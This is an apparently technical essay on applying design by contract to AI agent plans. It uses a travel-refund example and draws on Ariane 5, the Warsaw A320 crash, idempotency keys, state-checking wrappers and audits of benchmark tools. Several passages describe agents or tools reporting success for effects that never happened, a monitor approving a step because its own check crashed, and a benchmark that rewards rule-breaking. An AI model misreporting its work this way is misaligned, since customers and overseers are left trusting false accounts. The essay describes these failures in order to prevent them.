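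A plan can easily run into this problem if, for example, the fare system allows three lookups per session and an earlier step uses all of them. The refund step will then fail when it tries to read the fee. A rule about the whole sequence of calls, such as those ContrAgent enforces, could limit the earlier step to two lookups, so that the fault is assigned to that step and not to the refund step.

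Programmers can rerun the prime-number program after tightening each contract to see where the blame shifts. The agency can't repeat a real refund, but it can check the stricter clauses against the logged readings if the log contains the values needed to check them.

Exact blame may matter less than researchers expected. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2021) studied programs that mix code with and without declared types, and found that imprecise blame usually helped as much as provably correct blame. A follow-up, *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2*, found that blame substantially improved the debugging hints from one kind of run-time check. For an agency, this suggests naming a likely culprit early and correcting the diagnosis if it is wrong.

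### Trying again or failing openly

Finding out what is at fault may take days, but the plan has to respond immediately. Meyer distinguishes an exception, which means one attempt to fulfil the contract has not worked, from a failure, which means the routine cannot fulfil it at all. After an exception, the routine may try again if it has a reasonable chance of success. Otherwise it must give up and report the failure to its caller, which Meyer calls "organized panic". Either way, it must first restore the invariant. He also allows for rare false alarms, such as a signal that the user has resized a window, after which the program can usually continue.

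In Eiffel, a `rescue` clause contains the response to an exception. A routine that reads the cancellation fee could make up to three attempts:

```
read_fee (b: BOOKING): INTEGER
    local
        failures: INTEGER
    do
        Result := fare_rules.cancellation_fee (b)
    rescue
        failures := failures + 1
        if failures < 3 then
            retry
        end
    end
```

The counter starts at zero and keeps its value between attempts. After the third failed lookup, the routine ends without a `retry`, and its caller gets an exception and can likewise retry or fail. If no routine in the call chain recovers, the program stops and prints a history of what went wrong.

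The `rescue` clause has to restore the invariant, but it doesn't have to satisfy the routine's postcondition. Meyer compares the body of a routine to a cook, who has to prepare meals and may assume that the restaurant isn't on fire, and the `rescue` clause to a firefighter, who only has to put the fire out. If the payment service breaks down just after the agency has cancelled a booking, the plan can't pay the customer, but it can restore the invariant on cancelled bookings by opening a case with staff, and then report that the refund failed.

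Meyer objected strongly to handlers that hide a failure. In one textbook on the programming language Ada, he found a square-root routine that responded to a negative number by printing a message and returning normally to its caller. The caller, which might be computing the path of a missile, would then continue with a meaningless result. An agent's tool does the same if it catches a payment error, writes it to a log and returns "done". The agent will then email the customer about a refund that was never made. A monitor similarly hides a failure if it approves a step because its own check crashed.

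For a plan, Meyer's two options become four:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The problem is probably temporary, and repeating the step is harmless | The fare system times out |
| Replan | A premise is false, but there may be another way to reach the goal | The fee turns out to be €90 before the cancellation |
| Hand to a person | The plan lacks evidence or authority, or the clause looks wrong | The refund went to a replacement card |
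| Stop | Any further step could add to the damage | The refund total exceeds €240 |

Retrying and replanning are both new attempts to reach the goal. Handing over and stopping both end the attempt in an orderly way, which design by contract calls "organised panic", so both require a report of which clause failed and what the plan has already changed.

Retrying a fee lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment after a lost reply may pay the customer twice. A retry is also unlikely to help if the cause of the failure remains. A model that misread the fare rules may well misread them again, and so may a second copy, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to fail together.

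Replanning resembles the older idea of a recovery block, in which a program restores the state from before its first attempt and then tries another method. Meyer thought saving and restoring the whole state would be too slow for most practical programs. With a plan, restoring it is often impossible, because the agency has already cancelled a booking or sent an email. The new plan should therefore start from fresh readings of the current state and go through the advance check again.

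### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket shows how much damage the wrong response can do. On 4 June 1996, it broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a number that was too large for its storage format.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, nearly all of it from Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this meant that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, controllers could resume it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers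 kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment code computed a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit.

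The engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this assumption against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

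The conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to report any exception, store the details and shut down its processor. This is sensible for a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over, but the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, the rocket veered sharply, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

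Both units had detected the error, and their hardware was healthy. The Board concluded that the units could have continued to send their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending such data. It also criticised the programme's assumption that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended the opposite assumption.

The safe response to a failed check also depends on which step the plan has reached. Before the cancellation, the agency can stop and lose only time. Between the cancellation and the refund, stopping without opening a case leaves the customer with neither the booking nor the money. A failure report also has to look different from a result. If a payment service returns the error code 180 in the field where the plan expects an amount in euros, the agent could mistake it for a successful refund.

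The Board also had trouble getting the evidence. The rocket transmitted failure details only from whichever unit failed first, so investigators had to recover the other unit from the debris, which had fallen mostly on mangrove swamp and savanna. The Board recommended sending more data whenever a component fails. An agent's failure report should likewise reach a system that will survive if the agent crashes.

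### The dispute over contracts

In *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997), Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer called the loss a "reuse specification error". The software had worked within a limit on Ariane 4, but the code itself didn't state the limit. They proposed adding a precondition to the conversion routine:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
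```

They thought this would probably have prevented the crash. Tests with the checks switched on might have caught the error. Checks during the flight might have too, though they doubted that the computer had time to run them. They put most weight on review, arguing that a competent quality team would have compared every call with the routine's precondition and seen that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it.

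Ken Garlington, an engineer who worked on flight-control software, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He pointed out that the proposed precondition is wrong. It tests an integer, but the error occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the check would have come too late. It also has no lower limit, although a large negative number would cause the same failure.

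Garlington's other objections apply even to a correct clause. The engineers had judged the overflow improbable, so they might never have written the clause. Reviewers of the unit's software would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to evaluate it, and the specification didn't include the trajectory. Tests with the checks on would have passed, because nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5's flight conditions. Switching the checks off after testing would have changed the program's timing and compiled code, so the rocket would have flown with different software from what the engineers had tested. If the checks had stayed on in flight, a failed precondition would have raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

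He argued that a realistic test of the whole system would have exposed the error without any contracts. The Board agreed that such a test was feasible and could have detected the problem. The engineers had planned to include the real units in their simulations but decided in 1992 to use software models instead.

Some critics thought Jézéquel and Meyer were advertising their language. Robert Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, accepted that a component should come with a complete statement of its requirements. But he found the claim that Eiffel would have saved the rocket "entirely unjustified", since many other precautions could also have saved it. In reply to Garlington, Jézéquel wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the crash. He argued that it is necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting.

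The Board's report supports him on that narrower point. It found that the unit's specification did not mention the restrictions that followed from its design, and that a mandatory declaration of such limits would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. But the Board wanted this declaration in the specification, not necessarily in the code. Garlington's critique shows that a stated limit helps only if somebody compares it with accurate data about the new use. "Probably yes" seems too confident, because the partners had agreed to leave out the data needed for that comparison.

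The dispute also shows that blame depends on the contract's terms. An overflow in the conversion is the supplier's bug if there is no precondition, because the routine accepted a number it couldn't handle, but adding the precondition makes the same overflow the client's bug. The supplier of the units had followed the specification it was given, which neither stated the limit nor described the new trajectory.

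An AI plan can inherit a limit in the same way. Suppose the agency's refund tool stores amounts in cents as 16-bit signed integers, so it can handle up to €327.67. It works for years on short flights, and then the agency starts selling long-haul tickets. If the tool's contract states the limit, the advance check will reject a plan to refund €400. It will also reject a plan that computes the amount later and gives no upper bound, because it can't prove that the amount will fit. This partly answers Garlington's objection about missing data. A human reviewer without the trajectory data might have assumed that the old safety margin still applied, but a proof requires a bound.

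## Confirming that an effect in the outside world took place

A stated limit can stop the refund tool from accepting an amount it can't handle, but the agency can't use it to check whether a customer got the money. Meyer didn't design contracts for that, since their clauses govern only dealings between pieces of software. For example, the Eiffel tutorial leaves erroneous user input to ordinary if-statements, and a payment company's reply is also input from outside.

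Eiffel also requires that a routine's precondition mention only things its clients can read, so that a client can check whether it has met the precondition. If the agency applied the same rule to postconditions, it would have to leave out "the customer's bank account has gained €180", which is the result the plan is meant to achieve.

### The promise, the check and the assumption that joins them

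People who write software requirements have a vocabulary for this gap. They separate the machine (the computer and its program) from the environment (the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect). Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* defines a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the environment. A specification is narrower, because it mentions only things that the environment and the machine share, and constrains only those that the machine controls. Pamela Zave, who developed these ideas with Jackson, holds that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements.

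A specification therefore needs help to reach the requirement. The help comes from domain knowledge, which is a set of claims about how the environment behaves whatever the program does:

domain knowledge ∧ specification ⇒ requirement

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches this to students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. The formula has the same form as the implications a program proves when it chains a plan's contracts together, but no program can prove the domain knowledge, so somebody has to find out whether that knowledge is true.

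The table applies the formula to the refund and to an aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing.

| | Refund | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The customer's account gains €180 within five days | The reversers work when the aircraft is on the ground, and only then |
| Specification | The payment company's refund total for the booking rises by €180 | The reversers work when both main landing-gear struts are compressed, and only then |
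| Domain knowledge | Every refund in the company's records reaches the customer's account within five days | The aircraft is on the ground when both struts are compressed, and only then |

The landing column describes the Airbus A320 in simplified form. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and with the right wing slightly low. By then the wind had shifted and was partly behind them. According to the Polish investigators' report, the right landing gear touched down 770 metres from the start of the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

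For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground, but only one strut was compressed, so the reversers stayed locked. The spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, also stayed down. They could have deployed without the second strut being compressed if the wheels had been turning fast enough, but they weren't, probably because the wheels were sliding on a film of water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

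The investigators mainly faulted the crew's decisions during the approach, but added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes. The braking logic worked as its designers had specified. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* describes this kind of failure, in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the results may still be disastrous. It lists faulty reasoning about the environment as one cause.

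The designers had a good reason to require strong evidence of a landing, because a reverser that deploys in flight can bring an aircraft down. A more lenient test would therefore not necessarily have been better. The refund check also has to balance two errors. With too lenient a check, the agency may tell a customer that the money is on its way when it isn't, and with too strict a check, it may conclude that a completed refund has failed and pay it again.

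An agency can at least write the assumption down, so that a reviewer can dispute it. It should also explain in plain words what each query refers to. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on Zave and Jackson's work, calls such an explanation a designation. The refund contract could gain two sections, neither of which a machine can test:

```
    designate
        payments.refund_total (b):
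            the sum of all refunds for b that the payment
            company has recorded as completed
    assume
        credited:
            a completed refund reaches the customer's
            account within 5 days
```

The designation settles whether the total includes refunds that the company has accepted but not yet carried out. The assumption `credited` is false if, for example, the customer has closed the account and the bank sends the money back. In that case, the clause `refunded` would be true on the day of the refund, but the customer would still have nothing a week later.

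The agency can assume less by checking evidence closer to the customer. The payment service's reply is the most distant evidence. The company's refund records are better, and a report of returned payments is better still, but it may take days to arrive. A plan could confirm the refund from the records on the same day and schedule a query for returned payments on the sixth day. The email to the customer should claim only what the evidence supports, so on the first day it can say "We have issued your refund" but not "You have received your refund."

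### When a lost reply leaves two possibilities

The agent's program often lacks even indirect evidence that an action took effect. Suppose it sends a request for a €180 refund to a payment service and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The time-out is the same whether the request was lost before it reached the service, so that nothing was paid, or the service paid the refund and its reply was lost.

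Suppose the agency makes 1,000 refunds of €180 each, and 5% of the requests time out. Of these 50 requests, 60% succeeded anyway, so 30 customers have their money and 20 don't. If the agent repeats every request that timed out, it pays 30 customers twice, at a cost of €5,400. If it never repeats a request, it leaves 20 customers unpaid, and they are owed €3,600 in total.

A more capable model might learn from past cases that the payment has usually succeeded when a time-out occurs, and stop retrying. That would reduce the number of mistakes from 30 to 20, but more reasoning could not eliminate the rest, because a time-out looks the same whether or not the payment succeeded.

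Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states this as a formal condition. Let h and h′ be two histories of what actually happened, and let Γ(h) be what the agent can observe of h through the tool's interface. Let A(h) be the set of next actions that are safe and within policy after h. The interface is ambiguous if

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The payment went through in history h but not in history h′, so the agent should retry the payment only in h′. The agent sees the same thing in both histories, but no action is right in both.

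The impossibility follows because an agent that receives the same observation after both histories has to choose in the same way, and whatever it chooses is wrong in at least one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent retries with probability q, it goes wrong with probability q after h and 1 − q after h′. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be zero.

The formula also contains both remedies. An interface can reveal the state, so that Γ(h) and Γ(h′) differ, for example through a query that returns the status of a specific refund. Or it can make one action safe in both histories, so that the two sets overlap, without revealing which history is the true one. Interfaces usually do this with an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the payment service recognises it as a copy and doesn't pay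 again, so resending the request with the same key is right in both histories.

The condition matters most where the agency wants the agent to finish the job by itself. Handing the case to staff is usually safe whether or not the payment went through. If the agency's policy allows that after every time-out, the two sets already overlap and the interface is not ambiguous in Wang's sense, although 50 people a month might still have to wait for somebody to look into their refunds.

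Since July 2026, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, has let an agent keep a lasting reference to a long-running task and ask for its status. Wang points out that the extension does not determine whether repeating a request repeats its effect, or what evidence is enough to show that the effect took place. Each tool's supplier has to state both.

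#### What better interfaces changed

Wang tested the idea on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison kept the task, starting state, fault and model fixed and changed only the interface. In the test that corresponds to the refund, the simulated service carried out the action and generated a reply, then dropped the reply. Only one of the two interfaces gave each action an identity, which let the service recognise a repeat. Another test put false reports into the replies, such as "success" when the requested change was missing, and compared agents that could check the stored state with agents that couldn't.

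| Change to the interface | Measure | Matched pairs | Improvement in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats are recognisable | Duplicate effects | 72 | 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Agent can check the outcome | Wrong final claims | 144 | 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |
| Agent can check the outcome, after a partly completed action | Correct final claims | 27 | 51.9 (25.9 to 77.8) |

Wang repeated the duplicate test on a real database, where a completed change survives a restart. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects, and the stronger ones produced none.

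The results for final claims varied widely between the models, which the average doesn't show. Checking the outcome reduced wrong claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT. GPT received the evidence, but it was already cautious about claiming success and so avoided the errors that the check would have caught. It also gained less than the other two from the protection against duplicates. A careful model can therefore avoid some of the errors that a good interface would prevent, although Wang's argument implies that it can't avoid all of them.

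Because Wang injected the faults on purpose, these figures apply only once a fault has occurred and don't show how often real payment services lose a reply. The duplicate test also covers only half of the dilemma, since the service had always carried out the action before the reply disappeared. An agent that never repeated an action would have produced no duplicates in that test, but it would have left 20 customers unpaid in the invented case.

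### Checking before trying again

Many existing services offer no idempotency keys, and an agency can't redesign them. It can put a program between the agent and the tool that looks at the stored state before it allows a second attempt. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built such a wrapper. A clear success or a clear failure goes straight back to the agent. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits, evaluates the action's postcondition on the current state, and acts on one of three verdicts. For the refund, it would work like this:

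| What the wrapper finds | Verdict | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The records show the €180 refund | True | Continue with the email |
| The records are up to date and show no refund | False | Send the request again |
| The records may be out of date, or the query fails | Unknown | Wait and look again |

The wrapper needs the unknown verdict because many systems keep several copies of their data and update them one after another. A query just after a refund may reach a copy that hasn't been updated yet and return "no refund". A wrapper with only two verdicts would accept that answer and pay the refund again.

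The contract should specify how long to wait after a payment is attempted before treating its absence from the records as evidence that it didn't happen. If the payment company promises that refunds appear within two minutes, a check that finds no refund after ten seconds should return "unknown", and one that finds none after three minutes should return "false". Without such a promise, the agency has to measure the delay or treat every missing refund as unknown.

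The contract also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. In Mansoor and colleagues' published algorithm, the wrapper returns "failure" once it has used up its attempts, even if the last verdict was unknown. For a refund, that would be a mistake, because an agent that receives "failure" may start a new refund, write a new plan or apologise to the customer even though the payment went through. The wrapper should return "unknown" and pass the case to a person, along with the time of the request and every reading taken since.

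The check should also look for this particular refund. If the wrapper compares only the totals before and after, the check could pass because a colleague made a refund in the meantime, even if the wrapper's own refund failed.

#### What an idempotency key adds

The wrapper can read the records correctly and still refund the customer twice. Suppose the original request is stuck in a queue. The wrapper waits three minutes, finds no refund because the records don't include requests still on their way, and sends a second request. Then the first one arrives, and the customer gets €360. An idempotency key prevents this, because the payment service applies whichever copy arrives first and ignores the other.

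The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ between refunds. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's name, the type of action, the details of the request and the current time, rounded to an interval. If the interval is an hour, an agent that sends a request at 14:59, crashes, and recomputes the key at 15:01 gets a different key and may pay twice. If the agency owes a customer two goodwill payments of €20 on the same booking and sends both within the same clock hour, the service may treat the second as a duplicate of the first. Including the agent's name also causes trouble when another agent takes over an unfinished plan, because the new agent's name changes the key.

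It is safer to create a random key when the agency approves the plan and store it with the refund step before sending anything. Any executor that resumes the plan can then reuse the key. If the plan changes and the customer is now owed €150, the agency first has to find out what happened to the old refund, and then create a new key for the new one.

We can now add these methods to the invented case, assuming that repeated requests always get through, no request is stuck in a queue, and a query made immediately after a time-out misses 3 of the 30 completed refunds because the records lag.

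| Method | Customers paid twice | Customers not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Never retry | 0 | 20 |
| Always retry | 30 (€5,400) | 0 |
| Check at once, then retry if no refund is visible | 3 (€540) | 0 |
| Wait until the records are up to date, check, then retry | 0 | 0 |
| Always retry with the same key | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the key works as well as the patient check and gets the money out sooner. But the payment company has to recognise the repeated request, and many companies store keys only for a limited time. A key also doesn't show the agent whether the refund happened. If the second request times out too, the agent can safely send a third, but it still needs to read the records before it emails the customer. The agency should therefore use both the key and the check for payments.

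#### How well the wrapper did

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed data, partly completed actions and conflicting changes at three rates. At the highest rate, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them. Each cell in the table covers 25 runs.

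| Task | Fault rate | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper | p for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
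| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference in duplicates at least this large if the wrapper had no effect. The paper's summary describes the reduction as significant in all settings, but in the customer task it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05 at low and medium fault rates. With 25 runs per cell, this near miss is weak evidence against the wrapper. Duplicates fell in every setting, and the reductions at the high fault rate are far too large to be chance. The difference in success is significant only in the customer task at the high fault rate.

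The comparison favours the wrapper, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking the state and to leave out idempotency keys. The results therefore measure how much harm blind retries do. An agent without such instructions might have checked the customer record on its own.

The wrapper also left duplicates in a fifth of the runs at the high rate, even though it sent a key with every attempt and a working key should allow only one effect. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the model sometimes repeated an action as a new request with a new key. If so, one key per step of the plan would have worked better than one per call.

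In a separate experiment on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with one that checked the state but never retried.

| Method | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry can repair a real failure but is also another chance for something to go wrong. The mix of faults probably matters too, since retries had little to repair if most of the actions that timed out had taken effect. In the invented case, where 40% of the time-outs were real failures, an agent that never retried would have to pass 20 refunds to staff. For a sum of €180, that may be worth doing to avoid double payments.

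The customer task also shows how easily a postcondition can omit the main promise. The task requires exactly one welcome message, and Mansoor and colleagues chose it because a blind retry might send two. But the postcondition they state for it covers only the customer's status and activation date:

status is active ∧ activation date is not empty

A run that sent five messages, or none, would satisfy the condition. This may be why the wrapper could reach 100% success at the high fault rate while a fifth of the same runs contained duplicates. To express the full promise, the condition needs another clause, such as `messages.count (customer, "welcome") = 1`. The invoice condition is also incomplete. It tests the invoice's number and amount but not whether the agent set the record's status to "recorded".

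### Tools that report success without the effect

The wrapper checks the state only when a reply is unclear, so if a tool reports success for a change that never happened, the wrapper passes on the false report. It is hard to say how common such reports are among commercial services, but Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for them in the simulated tools that researchers use to test agents. For three of the four benchmarks, they wrote contracts based on each tool's description, recorded the stored state before and after a call, and tested whether the described change had occurred. For the fourth, MedAgentBench, they compared the code with the descriptions by hand.

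In 34 tools that are supposed to change something, they confirmed seven defects. A further study of AgentDojo, the benchmark with hidden instructions from attackers, covered all 25 of its state-changing tools, and at least five did not do what their descriptions promise. Some examples:

| Tool | What the agent reads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a patient's record (MedAgentBench) | "POST request accepted and executed successfully" | No record changes |
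| Reserve a rental car (AgentDojo) | A confirmation that includes the end time | The tool never stores the end time |
| Change a scheduled payment (AgentDojo) | A message that the payment is updated | The agent can switch "recurring" on but not off |
| Cancel a calendar event (AgentDojo) | The event will no longer appear in the calendar | The event still appears in the calendar |

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated hospital system but deliberately does not carry out their writes to the patient record. The MedAgentBench paper openly states that the program checks only that a write request has a valid format. Bellibatlu and colleagues object only that the agent receives a message saying the write was carried out, and that neither its instructions nor the tool descriptions mention the simplification. An agent that reread the record to confirm its work would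 not find the write, and might reasonably try again.

MedAgentBench's scoring relies on the same message. In all 150 tasks that require a write, the scoring code judges the write from the conversation log and never reads the written record back. It reads other stored data in 90 of these tasks. The published success rates for the 150 tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether an agent sent the right request.

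Scoring based on stored data can also go wrong if the tool is faulty. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. According to the tool's description, the line must be active, but somebody had disabled that check in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution uses the tool and made the agent's script suspend the line first and reactivate it afterwards. The benchmark gave full marks to all 1,120 runs. When they repaired the tool to reject suspended lines, all 1,120 failed. The benchmark would therefore reward an agent for breaking the rule. This doesn't show that any published score is wrong, because none of the reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line.

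The audit probably missed defects of the same kind. In a trial with deliberately planted faults, the checker missed most of them, usually because none of its test calls exposed the fault. It also raised false alarms on two of five harmless cases that resembled defects. In one, the agent set a reservation's baggage count to the value it already had, and the checker treated the lack of change as evidence that the tool had ignored the request. A refund postcondition that compares totals could raise a similar false alarm after a repeated request with the same key, because the second request correctly changes nothing.

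In the calendar example, the tool sets the event's status to "cancelled", so a postcondition that reads the status would pass. A postcondition that lists the day's events would fail, because the list includes events regardless of their status. Both could be labelled "the event is cancelled", but only the second tests for the effect promised in the description. Similarly, the agency has to decide whether "the booking is cancelled" means that a field in its own system has been set or that the airline has released the seat.

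The clause `refunded` already avoids the simplest of these problems because it checks the payment company's records rather than the reply to the request. But the same company supplies both, so one fault could affect both. Before trusting a new payment service with customers' money, the agency could send a small refund to its own card, wait five days and check the bank statement. This tests the assumption `credited` directly, and the agency can repeat the test whenever the service changes.

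## Undeclared changes, changes made by others, and effects that cannot be undone

The plan may have done harm that a postcondition about the refund total doesn't catch, even if €180 has reached the right card. The refund tool may have changed a record it had no reason to change. An employee may have changed the booking after the agent checked it. Or a later step may fail after the agency has done something it can't undo.

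### Changes that nobody declared

The refund contract's frame clause, "changes only the refund records of b", is short, but the same promise takes far more text in ordinary postconditions. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"*, give examples of specifications that become long, awkward and hard to change because they can't express that a procedure "changes nothing else". The writer has to state separately that each of the other values stays the same. Borgida (1992), in *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications*, calls such statements frame axioms.

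Suppose the agency's systems hold 40 kinds of fact, and each of its 30 tools changes two of them. A complete set of contracts needs 30 × 38 = 1,140 frame axioms, and a 41st kind of fact could add 30 more. A frame clause replaces all of them with one rule. If F is the list of things that a step may change, then

for every x outside F: x = old x

AI researchers had the same problem two decades earlier, when they tried to describe actions in logic. The STRIPS planner avoided it with the assumption that an action changes only what its description lists. The assumption is safe inside a planner's own model of the world, but a real tool may make changes that its description omits.

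JML, a contract language for Java, and Dafny, the proof tool that Soteria uses, let authors write a frame as a `modifies` clause. Ferreira's *Software Specification*, a set of lecture slides, has this example of an object that stores one number:

```
method setValue(v: int)
    ensures data == v
    modifies this
{ data := v; }
```

According to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*, a method may change the objects listed in its `modifies` clause and any new objects it creates. The clause permits changes but doesn't require them. When it lists an object, it covers everything that object might store, so "changes only the booking" is a much weaker promise than "changes only the booking's status".

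Dafny can prove that code stays within its frame only if it can read the code. For anything else, it relies on the declaration, and a wrong declaration can make the proof unsound. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page from Dafny's wiki, describes a table of entries stored outside the program. The method `Put` adds an entry, and the function `content` returns all the entries. If `content` isn't declared to depend on the outside table, Dafny assumes that its result can't change while its input stays the same. Dafny then concludes that the table is still empty after `Put`, which contradicts the declared guarantee that `Put` adds the new entry. With this contradiction, Dafny can prove any statement, including `false`.

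A plan checker could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the reservation system refunds €180 when the agent cancels a booking. The contract's author adds this to the cancellation tool's postcondition but forgets to add refund records to its frame clause. The checker then keeps the earlier refund total of €0 and also accepts the new total of €180. From this contradiction it can "prove" every later precondition, including the one on the fee. Soteria's rule that every stage must be reachable should expose the mistake, because no state can have both totals.

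#### Comparing the state before and after

One way to enforce a frame is to compare the stored data before and after a run. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, do this in Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the data. When the agent stops, a program extracts the changes and checks them, and the attempt passes only if every check passes. The checks reject missing and wrong changes as well as extra ones, such as an edit to another customer's order. They ignore the sequence of calls the agent made, so any sequence that leaves the right final state can pass.

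Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of attempts overall and all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B passed at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Li and colleagues also assigned each failed attempt a single main cause. On average, 10.3% of failures were wrong updates, in which the agent changed something but left the data in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. The share ranged from 1.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 27.8% for o3-pro. This category combines wrong values with changes to the wrong record, so it can't be used to measure how often agents changed something outside the frame.

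The comparison works well there because the databases are small (the largest has 30 tables and 231 rows) and nobody else uses them. If the travel agency compared its own bookings this way, it would also detect changes its employees made in the meantime, and it would find an unwanted change only after the tool had made it.

#### Withholding access

The agency can prevent some unwanted changes by giving a step access only to what its frame clause lists. SHILL, a scripting language, takes this approach. A SHILL script can use only the files and other resources its caller passes to it, and a contract on the script limits what it may do with each one. The contract might let the script read a file but not write to it. For the refund, the agency could issue a credential that works for one booking and permits only refunds.

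Access limits and comparisons catch different mistakes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses both for commands that an agent runs. The system runs each command in a copy of the working folder, lets it write only there, and blocks network access unless the tool has declared a need for it. It then lists every file that the command created, changed or deleted. In one test case, a cleanup command deletes many files inside the folder it has permission to use. Access limits can't stop that, but the number of deletions exceeds a set maximum, so Cordon discards them before they reach the real folder.

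To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out folders that change often, including the one where Git keeps a project's history. The comparison might therefore miss a harmful change in those folders.

Neither method covers a system that nobody thought to list. Suppose the payment company deducts loyalty points whenever it issues a refund. The agent has stayed within its permissions, and comparing bookings and payments shows only the refund. The agency would probably learn about the deduction from the company's documentation, a trial refund or a complaint.

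### Changes between the check and the action

The monitor reads the booking's status before it requests the refund, but somebody can change the status in between. For example, the customer could phone, and an employee could put them back on the flight using the original payment.

| Time | Event | Booking | Refund total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The monitor checks the preconditions | Cancelled | €0 |
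| 14:00:01 | The employee restores the booking | Active | €0 |
| 14:00:02 | The payment service refunds €180 | Active | €180 |
| 14:00:03 | The monitor checks the postconditions and the cap | Active | €180 |

Every check passes. The refund total rose by €180, the money went to the right card, and the total is below €240. But the customer now has both the seat and the money. A postcondition that rereads the booking's status would reveal this problem but not prevent it. Shortening the gap between the check and the payment would only make the problem rarer.

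The concurrent version of Eiffel treats a precondition on a shared object as a condition to wait for. In an ordinary program, waiting would be pointless because no other program can make a false precondition true. But when several programs share a queue and a client finds it empty, another program may soon add an item. The routine the client called starts once the client has exclusive use of the queue and the queue contains an item, and the client keeps exclusive use until the routine ends.

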